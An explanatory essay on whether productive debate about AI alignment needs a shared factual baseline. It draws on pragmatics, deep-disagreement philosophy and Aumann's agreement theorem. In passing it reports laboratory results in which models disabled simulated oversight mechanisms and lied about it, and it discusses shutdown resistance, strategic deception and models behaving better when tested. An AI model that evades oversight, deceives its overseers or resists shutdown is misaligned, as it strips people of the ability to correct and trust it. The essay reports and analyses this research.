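# Does productive discussion of AI alignment require agreement on the facts?

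## What is a shared factual baseline, and what might it be needed for?

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the objectives people intend. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, call a system aligned to a particular party if it pursues what that party intends, and misaligned if it pursues something else. Developers train modern systems instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, and training can produce a goal that only happened to match the intended one during training. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

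People disagree about what such errors would cause in far more capable systems. Some experts find human extinction plausible. Others think AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites two computer scientists at the extremes. Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI (human extinction or a comparably severe and lasting collapse) at 99%, and Yann LeCun puts it at effectively zero.

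When there is a gap like that, some participants hold that the argument can't make progress until both sides accept the same facts. They are asking for a factual baseline, a set of claims about the current situation that everyone in a discussion accepts. Whether a discussion of alignment needs one depends on what belongs in the baseline and what the discussion is for.

### Five kinds of premise

Arguments about alignment rest on much besides facts. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, a study that measured where speakers on a podcast part ways over AI risk, sort premises into five types. One laboratory result is enough to illustrate them all. When researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs", Bengio and colleagues report, the models disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and made false statements about it when confronted. Someone arguing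 from that result might use any of these premises:

| Premise type | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Current fact | X is, or was, the case | In a laboratory test, models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism. |
| Forecast | X will happen | Future systems will disable real oversight mechanisms. |
| Causal belief | X causes, prevents or changes Y | Pursuing almost any goal leads a capable system to resist shutdown, because shutdown would keep it from the goal. |
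| Definition | X counts as Y | Behaviour counts as deception if it systematically produces false beliefs in others. |
| Evaluation | X is good, bad, better or worse | Delaying a useful system is better than running a small risk of losing control of it for good. |

The first two rows are easy to confuse. Anyone can check "Models behaved this way in a test" against the records of the experiment, but "Future systems will behave this way" requires further premises about how well the test resembles real use and how later systems will differ from earlier ones.

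Uuk and colleagues examined 19 empirical studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of human control, including strategic deception and autonomous replication (a system making and maintaining copies of itself). Three of the authors independently scored each study on whether its test measured the property, whether the test covered the whole property, and whether the findings would apply outside the experiment. No study scored high on the last criterion, known as external validity. They rated loss of control "weakly plausible" overall, which is a grade for the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability.

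A reader can therefore accept all 19 results as accurate and still reject a forecast based on them. The results could overstate a problem, because an artificial prompt may bring out behaviour that would never arise in ordinary use, or understate it, because a model that can tell a test from real deployment may behave better in the test. The studies also cover models released up to mid-2025, so some of the results describe systems that have already been replaced.

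People who agree on everything that happened can still disagree because they define terms differently. A chatbot that reliably repeats a popular error would count as deceptive under the definition in the table, from Bengio and colleagues. It might well not count as deceptive under the definition from Uuk and colleagues, which also requires that the system induce the false belief in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. "Loss of control" also has competing definitions. Uuk and colleagues say it occurs when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. Bengio and colleagues say the system must be outside anyone's control, with control extremely costly or impossible to regain. An erratic system that an engineer can switch off in a minute meets only the first definition. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) broadens the term in another way, arguing that humans can lose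 control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it.

Real arguments mix these types of claim, and current facts can be a small part of them. The philosopher Leonard Dung's argument that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, as Uuk and colleagues summarise it, has four premises: that people will be able to build AI capable of this, that they will build it because competing actors cannot coordinate to hold back, that some of it will be misaligned because alignment is technically very hard, and that misaligned AI will try to take power because power is useful for almost any goal. These premises are forecasts based on causal beliefs. Facts about present systems mainly support the first. The summary leaves out the evaluation that disempowerment would be bad, presumably because few readers would need it stated.

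By the definition of a factual baseline, only the first row of the table belongs in one. Many people who call for agreement on the facts want more than that. Second Thoughts' *What Are the Real Questions in AI?*, an essay written to launch a series of discussions on AI policy, lists five questions on which debate should centre:

- how large AI's impact will be, and when it will come
- whether a catastrophe could arrive without warning
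- whether international cooperation is feasible
- whether a world with one dominant power is safer than a world with several
- whether AI systems should have rights

The essay treats most of these as questions of fact, at one point "future fact", and concedes that the last may never be resolvable as a factual question, even in hindsight. It opens by contrasting two forecasts. In 2023, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a 15% chance that by 2030 there would be an AI capable of building a Dyson sphere (a structure that captures the sun's entire energy output). The economist Tyler Cowen's best guess was that advanced AI would add a quarter to a half of a percentage point to annual US growth. A shared baseline is a fairly modest requirement if it covers what models did in tests last year, but if it includes forecasts like these, the parties have to settle a large part of their dispute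 before they begin discussing it.

### Facts, concepts and standards

Two people may also not share the concepts that make the facts matter. The causal belief in the table is called instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as self-preservation. Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it, and 33% said the same of the alignment problem. The survey's abstract gives a different figure, that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, which does not match its own table of answers. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas. Only a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, and a correlation cannot show whether learning the concepts makes people worry or worrying leads people to learn them. Still,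 experts who have never come across the idea have not rejected any fact, because they have yet to consider the argument.

Concepts also shape how people describe an event that they agree happened. Field's respondents fell into two clusters, one viewing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. The first group might well call the disabling of the oversight mechanism a malfunction, while the second might say the system was pursuing its goal.

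Another distinct category is epistemic standards, which are shared rules for what counts as evidence, how to argue and when to change one's mind. For example, Uuk and colleagues tried several standards on the same studies. Their verdict on situational awareness, a model's ability to access and apply knowledge of itself and its circumstances, was "weakly implausible". Stricter scoring made it "highly implausible", and more generous scoring could have made it "weakly plausible".

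People can likewise differ over how much evidence lawmakers should have before they act. In the debate over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Second Thoughts discusses, the policy writer Dean Ball objected to regulating based on "almost entirely speculative risks". The blogger Scott Alexander compared the demand for prior harm to arguing against nuclear safety rules because no plant had yet melted down. They could disagree about this without disputing anything that had already happened. This too involves a value judgment, because how much evidence a person thinks is enough depends partly on which mistake they would rather make.

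Other standards concern how people argue. *Policy discussions follow strong contextualizing norms* uses a distinction from the writer Chris Leong. Under decoupling norms, a speaker may ask others to judge whether a claim is true separately from its implications. Under contextualizing norms, listeners may reasonably expect the speaker to address those implications, and may treat silence about them as evasion. If someone says that a safety rule would delay the most careful laboratory by six months, one listener might check the figure while another asks whether the speaker is trying to block the rule. The two listeners can agree on the figure and still each think the other argued badly.

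That post names LessWrong, an online forum, as a setting with very strong decoupling norms. The groups around LessWrong and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), here called the rationalist communities, study and practise better reasoning, and alignment is one of their central subjects. They are relevant to the question of a shared baseline because they have tried to share epistemic standards while leaving one another free to reach different conclusions.

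### What "productive" and "prerequisite" can mean

A discussion can be productive in at least four ways. The parties' views may move closer together. They may understand their disagreement better, for instance by discovering that they accept the same test results but disagree about how fast capabilities will grow. Their beliefs may become more accurate. Or they may become able to act together.

A discussion is often productive in one of these senses but not in another. Two people can converge on a mistake, say because one is more confident or more senior, in which case the discussion succeeds in the first sense but fails in the third. They can identify exactly where they disagree without either changing their mind. They can also act together without converging. Someone who thinks catastrophe is likely and someone who thinks the evidence is thin might both support independent risk assessments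 and incident reporting, which Uuk and colleagues recommend as a response to weak evidence. Koçak and colleagues point out that undecided members of the public can also gain from seeing where two opponents differ, even if the opponents gain nothing.

Advocates of a baseline do not always say which of these purposes they have in mind. Second Thoughts expresses the hope that turning to questions of fact will let people share expertise "in search of truth" and find ways to combine progress with safety. The first aim is accuracy and the second is joint action, and a baseline might help with one but do little for the other.

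"Prerequisite" is also ambiguous. It can mean that productive discussion is impossible without a baseline, or only that discussion goes better with one. A third possibility is that discussion produces the baseline, so requiring one at the start would mean requiring the result of the discussion before it begins.

The *International AI Safety Report* illustrates how people with very different forecasts can help produce a shared account of the evidence without first agreeing on those forecasts. It aims to advance a "shared understanding" of AI capabilities, risks and safeguards, and more than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition through successive drafts and reviews. Its senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton, who has argued that intelligent machines could endanger civilisation, and Arvind Narayanan, who expects progress towards human-level AI to take decades. Bengio and colleagues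 note that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any individual adviser.

Each reading requires different evidence. A single productive discussion between people without a shared baseline would refute the strict reading. Testing the weaker reading requires comparing discussions with and without agreed facts, among similar people on a similar subject. Supporting the reversed order requires examples of people who began without a baseline and ended with one. For each reading, the answer may depend on what "productive" means, so a result about convergence may not apply to accuracy.

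### The claim and the counter-view

The strongest version of the claim is that people who disagree about the situation cannot really argue about what to do. Someone who expects AI to make human labour obsolete within a few years and someone who expects it to add half a percentage point to economic growth will find each other's policies bewildering. Better reasoning about the policies will not help, because it starts from premises the listener does not hold. Second Thoughts concludes that where two sides seem to be describing different realities, "there will be no resolving the debate" until the underlying questions of fact become clearer.

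Established sciences seem to support this claim. Biologists share a framework of genetics, evolution and cells, and can send a newcomer who rejects it to a textbook. *no you need to write clearer*, a forum post about alignment research, calls that a luxury the field lacks, because its members share few assumptions and have no frame that they all find useful. If the claim is right, such a field will keep reopening its basic questions.

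The opposing view is that disagreement about the facts is a reason to talk, and often the most useful thing the parties bring to a discussion. People who see a situation differently look for different evidence and catch mistakes that like-minded colleagues would miss. Requiring agreement first would exclude the people best placed to find an error in the baseline, and would let whoever drafts it decide who may speak. A discussion can also be worthwhile without ending in agreement. Koçak and colleagues argue that identifying the reasons for a disagreement can inform policy even when the two sides come no closer, because each type of premise calls for a different response: research and critical tests for causal beliefs, accumulating evidence for forecasts, and translation, reframing or negotiation for definitions and values.

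## Why might discussion fail without common ground?

Ordinary conversation relies on shared background knowledge, and the idea that argument needs agreed facts extends this point. A woman who turns down a meeting by saying "I have to pick up my sister at the airport" assumes, without saying so, that her listener knows which meeting she means, what airports are for and why she can't be in two places at once. Without enough of this knowledge, he wouldn't recognise her remark as an excuse. An argument about AI depends on far more background than an excuse does, so it can fail in more ways.

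### What a conversation takes for granted

Common ground is what the participants in a conversation take for granted for its purposes, and know that the others take for granted. Stalnaker (2002), in *Common Ground*, begins with the simplest version, in which common ground consists of common beliefs. A group has a common belief if everyone believes something, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on without end. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) shows why the extra layers matter. Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, then separately sends Barney the same message. Both men know her plans, but neither knows that the other knows. If she writes to them jointly, either can mention her visit to the other without explanation. Philosophers dispute how many layers real people need, and Kent Bach and Robert Harnish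 stopped at three.

Participants can create common ground as they talk. For example, the woman's listener may not have known that she had a sister. He can tell from her remark that she expects him to take this for granted, and he will unless he has some reason to doubt her. The philosopher David Lewis called this accommodation. Speaking also creates common ground about the conversation itself. Stalnaker points out that even a listener whom no argument can persuade will come to believe that the speaker has said something.

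Accommodation, in which a listener accepts what a speaker takes for granted, works less well when that assumption is in dispute. Suppose someone says, "When models start hiding their goals, monitoring won't be enough." A listener who doubts that models have goals can't reply "Yes, it will" without seeming to grant that they do. He has to interrupt and challenge the assumption. If he doesn't notice it, the two will argue about monitoring without addressing their real disagreement, which is whether models have goals.

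People can discuss AI alignment without first agreeing on whether AI systems have goals. In his later work, Stalnaker defines common ground by acceptance, which is broader than belief and means treating a proposition as true for some purpose, as a scientist does with a working hypothesis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person can accept a proposition even when everyone in the conversation knows that he rejects it, although belief is the default. Someone who doubts that AI systems have goals can therefore say, "Suppose they do have goals. Why would monitoring fail?" and learn something from the answer.

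Accepting a premise for the sake of argument helps less when people have to decide what to do. A sceptic may be persuaded that monitoring would fail if models hid their goals, and still see no reason to fund anything better, because he thinks models don't hide their goals. So people can reason together without believing the same facts, but they may not reach a joint decision.

In *Grounding in Communication* (1991), the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan described how speakers establish common ground. On their account, what a speaker says becomes part of it only once the listener has given some evidence of understanding, for example by nodding, saying "uh-huh" or making a reply that fits. The two carry on until both believe that the listener has understood well enough for their current purpose. Two lawyers drafting a rule about "AI agents" therefore have to be more precise about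 the term than two strangers chatting.

A listener can understand a claim perfectly and still think it false. Clark and Brennan's account therefore gives people a reason to make sure they understand each other, but no reason to settle the facts first.

A listener can also fail to understand a claim when every word is familiar. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an alignment researcher and the founder of LessWrong, described one reason in *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (2007). Inferential distance is the number of steps of background reasoning a listener lacks to make sense of a claim. Yudkowsky suggested that people underestimate it because their ancestors lived in small bands whose members knew roughly the same things, so a speaker rarely had to explain more than one new idea at a time. That history is speculative, but the problem is easy to recognise. A specialist who states only the last of many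 steps will seem to be making an unsupported assertion. Yudkowsky recommends starting from something the listener already accepts and explaining every step from there to the claim.

Many of the AI experts Field surveyed knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence. To them, the claim that a capable AI would resist being shut down may sound like science fiction. An explanation could start with the observation that a person with almost any plan for tomorrow has a reason to stay alive tonight. The speaker and listener need to agree about that, but not about any current AI system.

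Sometimes the listener lacks a standard of reasoning that the speaker relies on. In Yudkowsky's example, a biologist can defend evolution to a physicist by calling it the simplest explanation, because physicists learn from the history of their subject to give simplicity great weight. The same argument won't impress someone who hasn't learned this.

### When people disagree about how to settle a dispute

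Patience and a good explanation can close an inferential distance, but some philosophers think that reasoning can't close other gaps at all. Fogelin (1985), in *The Logic of Deep Disagreements*, introduces the problem with an example of two people on a shopping trip. A man says he is taking a particular road because he wants to pick up the fish last. His companion tells him to go to the supermarket last instead, or the ice cream will melt. He objects that the traffic that way is horrible at this time of day, and his companion replies that it is Saturday. Each remark counts as a reason only because both people know the local roads and prefer their fish fresh and their ice cream frozen. Fogelin calls an exchange normal when the participants share a broad background of this sort and procedures for resolving disagreements.

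People can argue about facts they disagree on if they share a procedure for checking them. Two baseball fans who dispute which of two players hit more triples last year can look it up, as long as they both already trust the record book.

As people lose this shared background, Fogelin argues, argument becomes impossible, not merely inconclusive. He calls a disagreement deep when it comes from a clash of framework propositions, the underlying principles the parties would rely on to settle it. This can happen even when neither party is biased, confused or stubborn. In his example of abortion, the two sides can agree about when a fetus's heart starts beating and when brain waves first appear, and still disagree about its moral status. In his example of affirmative action quotas, they can agree on the whole history and all the statistics of discrimination, and still disagree because one side holds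 that only individuals can have moral claims and the other holds that groups can have them too.

Fogelin argues that the parties can't simply bring these principles into the open and discuss them, because they would find a whole system of mutually supporting beliefs and ways of acting rather than isolated propositions. He concludes, following Ludwig Wittgenstein, that the parties eventually run out of reasons to offer and can then only use persuasion.

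In both examples the parties have the facts but still cannot resolve their disagreement. Fogelin's argument therefore supports requiring shared principles and procedures much better than it supports requiring shared facts. But he says that deep disagreements may be uncommon, and that a person whose beliefs on one subject seem mad may be worth arguing with on another.

Lugg (1986), in *Deep Disagreement and Informal Logic*, objects that people who disagree about abortion and quotas do argue, some at a very high level, and that they share a great deal. He thinks Fogelin has the order wrong, because people usually arrive at shared beliefs by arguing rather than settle disputes by falling back on beliefs they already share. One side points out a strength in its own view that the other had missed, or finds a weakness in its opponent's, and both revise their positions. They may also negotiate a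 compromise that each can accept for the time being.

Lugg also argues against confining a debate to premises that both sides accept, because people should take account of all the relevant information they have. Under such a rule, each side would have to leave out some of what it considers evidence. In a debate about AI risk, the rule could exclude both the forecasts that alarm one side and the historical comparisons that reassure the other.

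He offers less support for his claim that argument tends to bring people together. He suggested in 1986 that the two sides on quotas were moving towards a position both could accept, yet Americans were still litigating affirmative action in the Supreme Court in 2023. Davson-Galle (1992), in *Arguing, Arguments, and Deep Disagreements*, agrees with Fogelin that some disagreements cannot be resolved rationally, but thinks a single proposition can be enough to cause one. If so, two people could share nearly all their beliefs and still be unable to settle their dispute.

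Feldman (2005), in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking*, argues that two people can resolve a disagreement by suspending judgment, even if they haven't resolved the issue. Suppose they disagree about who won the 1955 World Series, and each finds his answer in a different but equally trustworthy encyclopedia. Neither has a reason to prefer his own source, so both should suspend judgment until they learn more. This resolves their disagreement because neither still believes what the other denies. Feldman sees no reason to treat framework propositions differently. If the evidence is neutral on whether groups have moral claims, both sides should suspend judgment about that too.

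He considers three ways to defend Fogelin. The first is that the parties may have different evidence. He replies that they can tell each other about it, and that learning that someone has evidence is itself evidence. The second is that two people may reasonably draw different conclusions from the same evidence. He replies that they can then discuss which conclusion the evidence supports, and that someone who grants that the opposing conclusion is reasonable can hardly reject it as wrong. The third is that framework propositions may lie beyond rational assessment. In that case, he argues, nobody has grounds for thinking their own are correct, so suspending judgment again seems rational.

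Feldman's conclusion is weaker than it first appears because of how he defines a rational resolution. He counts one as available if arguments and evidence could be presented in some way that would make resolving the disagreement the rational response, whether or not the people involved would respond that way. By this definition, Yampolskiy and LeCun, who have opposite estimates of the danger, could have a resolution available even if no conversation would ever lead them to it.

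*Resolution of Deep Disagreement* (Henderson, 2020) distinguishes two readings of Fogelin. The first is that framework principles pose a special obstacle to rational resolution, and the second is that argument can become impossible because the participants lack common ground. Feldman answers the first, but anyone deciding whether a debate is worth holding needs an answer to the second. Suspending judgment also leaves practical questions open, and Feldman accepts that governments may have to adopt policies anyway. For example, a legislature that can't tell whether an AI system is dangerous must still permit or forbid it.

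The historian of science Thomas Kuhn found disputes about principles in physics and chemistry as well. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he used "paradigm" to mean, among other things, the achievements that give a scientific community its model problems and solutions. He argued that supporters of rival paradigms often disagree about which problems a theory has to solve and what would count as solving them. Many of Newton's critics thought that a theory of motion had to explain what makes bodies attract one another. Newton's theory gave the strength of the attraction but not its cause. More accurate observations of the planets couldn't settle whether that was enough, because the two sides disagreed about what a theory had to explain.

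Kuhn also held that a paradigm affects what scientists observe, so shared facts aren't always clearly separate from shared standards. But he thought supporters of rival paradigms could still communicate. Although they would partly talk past one another, they could learn to translate each other's terms.

### The same arguments about AI

Alignment researchers often call their field pre-paradigmatic, a term borrowed from Kuhn, which suggests that a paradigm will eventually arrive. The forum post *Disagreements about Alignment* warns that one may not. In most sciences, rival theories eventually predict different results, and researchers can run an experiment to test them. Rival plans for aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the post defines as AI at least as capable as humans across a range of domains, made predictions about systems that nobody could yet test. If the first such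 system turned out to be misaligned, researchers might not get a second attempt.

Researchers can try their plans on weaker systems, but they disagree about what the results show. An extreme optimist thinks a method that aligns weaker systems will also align AGI, while an extreme pessimist thinks success with weaker systems is no evidence about whether it will. The two could agree on every detail of an experiment and still disagree about whether it had solved the alignment problem. The post calls this disagreement perhaps the biggest barrier the field faces. Agreeing on the results wouldn't remove it, because the two have different standards of evidence, based on different causal beliefs about what changes as systems become more capable.

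*Disagreements about Alignment* recommends that researchers seek a limited consensus on whether a given research programme, if it succeeded, would contribute meaningfully to aligning AGI. They wouldn't have to agree on which programme is most promising, and they could go on pursuing different ones. To reach this consensus, they could write down the assumptions behind their plans, invite others to attack them, and hold conferences where critics say exactly which step they reject.

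Work on foundations takes researchers away from developing alignment methods. Participants may also defer to one person whose poor judgment rules out a good approach. And the work may be unnecessary if people find it easier to agree about a method once a developer has tried it on an AGI still in the laboratory. The post acknowledges these drawbacks but still favours some work on foundations, partly so that researchers can agree in advance what a solution would look like.

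Steve Newman, who wrote the Second Thoughts essay, puts more weight on facts. He argues that disputes about AI often look like clashes of values but rest on factual assumptions that neither side states. For example, the investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* describes "existential risk" and "trust and safety" as names for a long campaign against technology. This reads like an attack on people who value safety too highly. Newman says the underlying disagreement is factual, because opponents of regulation generally don't expect AI to be a very big deal, while supporters of regulation expect a massive impact, perhaps soon. His essay gives examples but doesn't measure how often disputes depend on such assumptions. Researchers can measure this, as Koçak and colleagues have tried to do.

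For example, *A Narrow Path*, a policy proposal, calls for an international system of AI oversight to avert the threat of extinction. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks an agreement to slow down would currently be unstable, because a country that gained a three-month lead could win outright. A supporter of the treaty can follow his argument without sharing his forecast, as long as she knows he is making one. She can then ask whether three months would really be decisive, or whether inspectors could catch cheating sooner. Newman himself advises readers to ask what a writer must believe for the writer's position to make sense, which they can do without adopting the belief. The problem in this case is an unstated assumption, and the parties can fix it by stating the assumption, even if they still disagree about it.

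Newman's conclusion that the facts must become clearer first is plausible if resolving a debate means that everyone comes to support the same policy for the same reasons. But the evidence that would clarify them may arrive only after the decision. Newman also allows that some disputes come from conflicting values, and these would remain even if the facts were clear.

Stating assumptions may not be enough if the two sides also use different words and methods. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain why they see no easy middle ground between their view and that of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress to superintelligence. They expect AI to have profound effects, as electricity did, but only gradually, because AI affects society when people deploy it, and faster progress in the laboratory doesn't remove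 the obstacles to deployment. Developers still have to turn models into products, users have to learn new habits, and organisations and laws have to change. Someone who combines premises from this account and *AI 2027* may end up with a contradictory position.

Narayanan and Kapoor call each view a worldview, meaning a bundle of assumptions, vocabulary, interpretations of evidence, methods, predictions and possibly values that reinforce one another. As an example of the trouble this causes, they describe their exchanges with the *AI 2027* team. The team often asks what the world will look like in 2027, and Narayanan and Kapoor answer that it will look much like 2025. When asked about 2035 or 2045, they decline to give a concrete scenario. The team sees this as a gap in their theory, but Narayanan and Kapoor think writing such scenarios is only worthwhile for someone who already holds the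 other view.

In another exchange, the problem was the definition of human ability. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied that there was no particular reason for evolution to have perfected human forecasting. But Narayanan and Kapoor had defined human ability as what people can do with their tools, including AI, and had explicitly rejected a biological definition. They read his reply several times and still couldn't tell where they disagreed with him. Clark and Brennan would say that the two sides had failed to ground the term "human ability".

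The dispute about how fast people are adopting AI is closer to a disagreement over current facts. Those who think adoption is unprecedented cite ChatGPT's 100 million users in about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that trying a product is different from building it into one's work. They note that almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. In a survey by the American Medical Association, most doctors reported using AI, but this included using it to transcribe dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to about 12% in 2024.

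Both sides could accept all of these numbers, but they disagree about which ones measure adoption, so they need a shared definition before more data will help. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that each side seems to grow more certain of its own interpretation as evidence accumulates, but they still want better measurement of the present, because people can't resolve their competing predictions without it. That is a good reason to work towards a factual baseline, but it doesn't show that people need one before they start talking.

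Narayanan and Kapoor's guide also contains some evidence against their pessimism. They say that their arguments about the economy and about safety barely overlap, so a reader can coherently accept one set and reject the other. Someone could expect slow economic change and still fear that people will fail to control AI, which looks very much like a middle position. They also report good results from eight to ten moderated conversations over the previous year, in which each side could stop and ask what the other meant. This is the participants' own impression, and nobody measured what changed. But the conversations took place without an agreed account of the facts, and Narayanan and Kapoor went on to write a joint essay with the *AI 2027* team.

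## Do people who share the same facts have to agree?

Narayanan and Kapoor could accept every adoption figure their opponents cite and still disagree about what the figures mean. Mathematicians and economists have worked out when such a disagreement implies that somebody is reasoning badly, at least for idealised reasoners. Their best-known result applies to people who started with the same beliefs, even if they have since seen different evidence.

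The reasoners in these results are Bayesians. A Bayesian gives every possibility a probability and revises it by a fixed rule, Bayes' rule, as evidence comes in. Her probability for a claim before seeing the evidence is her prior, and her probability afterwards is her posterior.

### Aumann's theorem

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that two people with the same prior must have equal posteriors for an event if those posteriors are common knowledge. This holds even if they reached their posteriors from quite different information.

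A common prior is more demanding than it sounds because the two people must start with the same probability for every possible state of the world. A state includes the evidence each might receive, so they must agree beforehand not only on how likely a model is to be aligned, but also on how likely an aligned model and a misaligned model are to pass a given test. Each person must then use Bayes' rule to update that prior on her own evidence.

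Common knowledge has the same endless layers as Stalnaker's common belief, with knowing in place of believing, so it requires more than each person knowing the other's posterior. Aumann points out that two people who tell each other their posteriors, and trust each other, have common knowledge of them.

The proof starts with the set of all possibilities that remain open given what is common knowledge between Ann and Bob. Ann's private evidence might be any of several things within that set, but she would give the event the same probability, say 70%, in every case, because otherwise her probability wouldn't be common knowledge. The event's probability across the whole set is an average of these identical figures, so it is also 70%. By the same reasoning, Bob's probability equals the event's probability across the set. Since Ann and Bob have a common prior, that probability is the same for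 both of them, so their figures must match.

### Agreeing by exchanging opinions

Aumann's proof describes people who already know each other's opinions. In *We Can't Disagree Forever*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) studied how people might come to know them. Two people with a common prior take turns stating a probability, and each revises their own after hearing the other's. In *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) restate their earlier result that such a dialogue always ends, with the two people in agreement.

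For example, in a card game, someone draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and Ann and Bob each estimate the probability that it is a 1 or a 4. Ann learns whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). Bob learns only whether it is a 4. Each knows what kind of clue the other gets. The card is a 1, so Ann's clue is "low" and Bob's is "not a 4".

1. Ann says 1/2, because one of her two remaining cards would count. Bob learns nothing from this, since she would also have said 1/2 if her clue had been "high".
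2. Bob says 1/3, because one of his three remaining cards would count. This tells Ann that the card isn't a 4, which she already knew.
3. Ann says 1/2 again, and this time Bob does learn something. If her clue had been "high", his answer would have left her with only the 3, and she would have said 0. The card must therefore be low.
4. Bob says 1/2.

The structure of the game comes from Aumann, who used it to show why common knowledge matters. Before anyone spoke, Ann could work out that Bob's figure was 1/3, and Bob could work out that hers was 1/2. Their figures still differed, because Bob couldn't tell whether Ann knew his.

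Ann changed Bob's mind by repeating herself. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found that, for any number of steps, they could construct a case in which two people repeat the same conflicting probabilities until the last step and then agree. Until then, an onlooker would think they were making no progress.

People who agree in this way may still miss something that sharing their evidence would have revealed. Suppose a light is on whenever two switches are in the same position, and two people can each see one switch. Each gives a probability of 1/2 that the light is on, and neither has any reason to change. If they told each other what they saw, they would know whether the light was on. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis show that such cases are rare in their model, where a single exchange of probabilities almost always leads to the answer that pooling the evidence would give. But the people in their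 model state exact probabilities and can work out what evidence must lie behind them, whereas a listener can infer little from "about 10%".

In Aumann's example, two people each toss the same coin of unknown bias four times in private. One gets three heads and the other gets one, so if every bias was equally likely at the start, they put the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3 and 1/3. They would have reached the same figures after a single toss each, if one had got heads and the other tails. If neither knows how many tosses the other made, each may be inclined to give more weight to their own tosses. They can still reach agreement by continuing to exchange figures, but it would be simpler to tell each other about the tosses. Similarly, someone who hears that Yampolskiy puts the chance of catastrophe at 99% learns very little about how much evidence he has.

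In *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that two people with a common prior need to exchange only on the order of 1/ε² messages to come within ε of each other with high probability, however much each of them knows. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) gives the bound as on the order of 1/(ε²δ), where δ is the chance of failure. That is about a thousand messages if ε and δ are both 10%, and about a million if both are 1%.

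But each message may take a lot of thought. Aaronson gave a procedure that people with limited computing power could follow, but *Tractable Agreement Protocols* notes that the number of calculations it needs grows faster than exponentially as ε shrinks. The procedure also assumes that people can work out the correct probability from any given evidence, which may itself be very hard.

Reaching agreement can also make people's estimates more accurate. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) proves that two people who follow a version of Aaronson's procedure will end up close to the estimate they would have made by pooling all their evidence, if their pieces of evidence are substitutes. Roughly, this means each piece is less useful to someone who already has the other. The two switches don't meet this condition, because seeing one is useless without seeing the other.

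### What persistent disagreement might reveal

Real people often still disagree after hearing each other out. In a forecasting study of AI risk, for instance, concerned and sceptical participants converged very little. In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, Cowen and Hanson (2004) ask what such persistent disagreement reveals about people. Cowen is the economist whose modest growth forecast Newman contrasted with Christiano's.

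They imagine John and Mary glimpsing a car as it speeds away. John thinks it was an old tan Ford, and Mary thinks it was a newer brown Chevy. Mary has no good reason to give her own glimpse more weight just because it was hers. If she has better eyesight, both of them have a reason to give her glimpse more weight. When two people reason like this, neither can predict whether the other's next estimate will be higher or lower than their own latest estimate. In ordinary arguments, this is easy to guess. For example, anyone can guess that LeCun will name a lower figure after hearing Yampolskiy's 99%.

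Cowen and Hanson report that similar results hold under much weaker assumptions than Aumann's. John and Mary needn't be certain that they heard each other correctly, and if they think a misunderstanding is unlikely, their estimates can differ only slightly. They can have many kinds of biases, as long as part of each person's mind treats that person's first impressions as data to correct. But the results still require a common prior.

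Cowen and Hanson therefore explain most disagreement by priors that favour the people who hold them. People assume, without much evidence, that they reason better than others. In one survey they cite, 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. People criticise this habit in others, for example when a judge sees no problem in hearing a case in which he has an interest. Cowen and Hanson call a disagreement dishonest when it arises mainly because people break standards of rationality that they hold others to. They think people usually do this by deceiving themselves, so a dishonest disagreement needn't involve lying.

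They don't conclude that typical disagreements are irrational. That would depend on which differences between priors are rational, a question they deliberately leave open.

Their evidence is also fairly loose. They estimate that if one academic in ten thousand were an honest truth-seeker by their standard, about ten pairs among two million academics who each had a thousand long conversations should have found each other and stopped having dishonest disagreements. They knew of no such pair, apart from possible cases of cult-like devotion, but they hadn't searched for one. They add that academics who accept the theory go on disagreeing, and take this as a sign that most people aren't fundamentally seeking the truth. But those academics would also go on disagreeing if they were seeking the truth from different priors.

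Some people treat the agreement described by Aumann's theorem as a goal. The LessWrong Wiki suggests that outside well-functioning prediction markets, people can probably only approximate it through careful deliberation. The creators of double crux, a technique for finding the claims a disagreement depends on, also connect their method with the theorem.

### Does rationality require a common prior?

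The economist John Harsanyi argued that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Aumann noted that his theorem might count as evidence against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions still disagree strongly. He didn't think this evidence was conclusive, because people can respect each other and still suspect each other of systematic bias.

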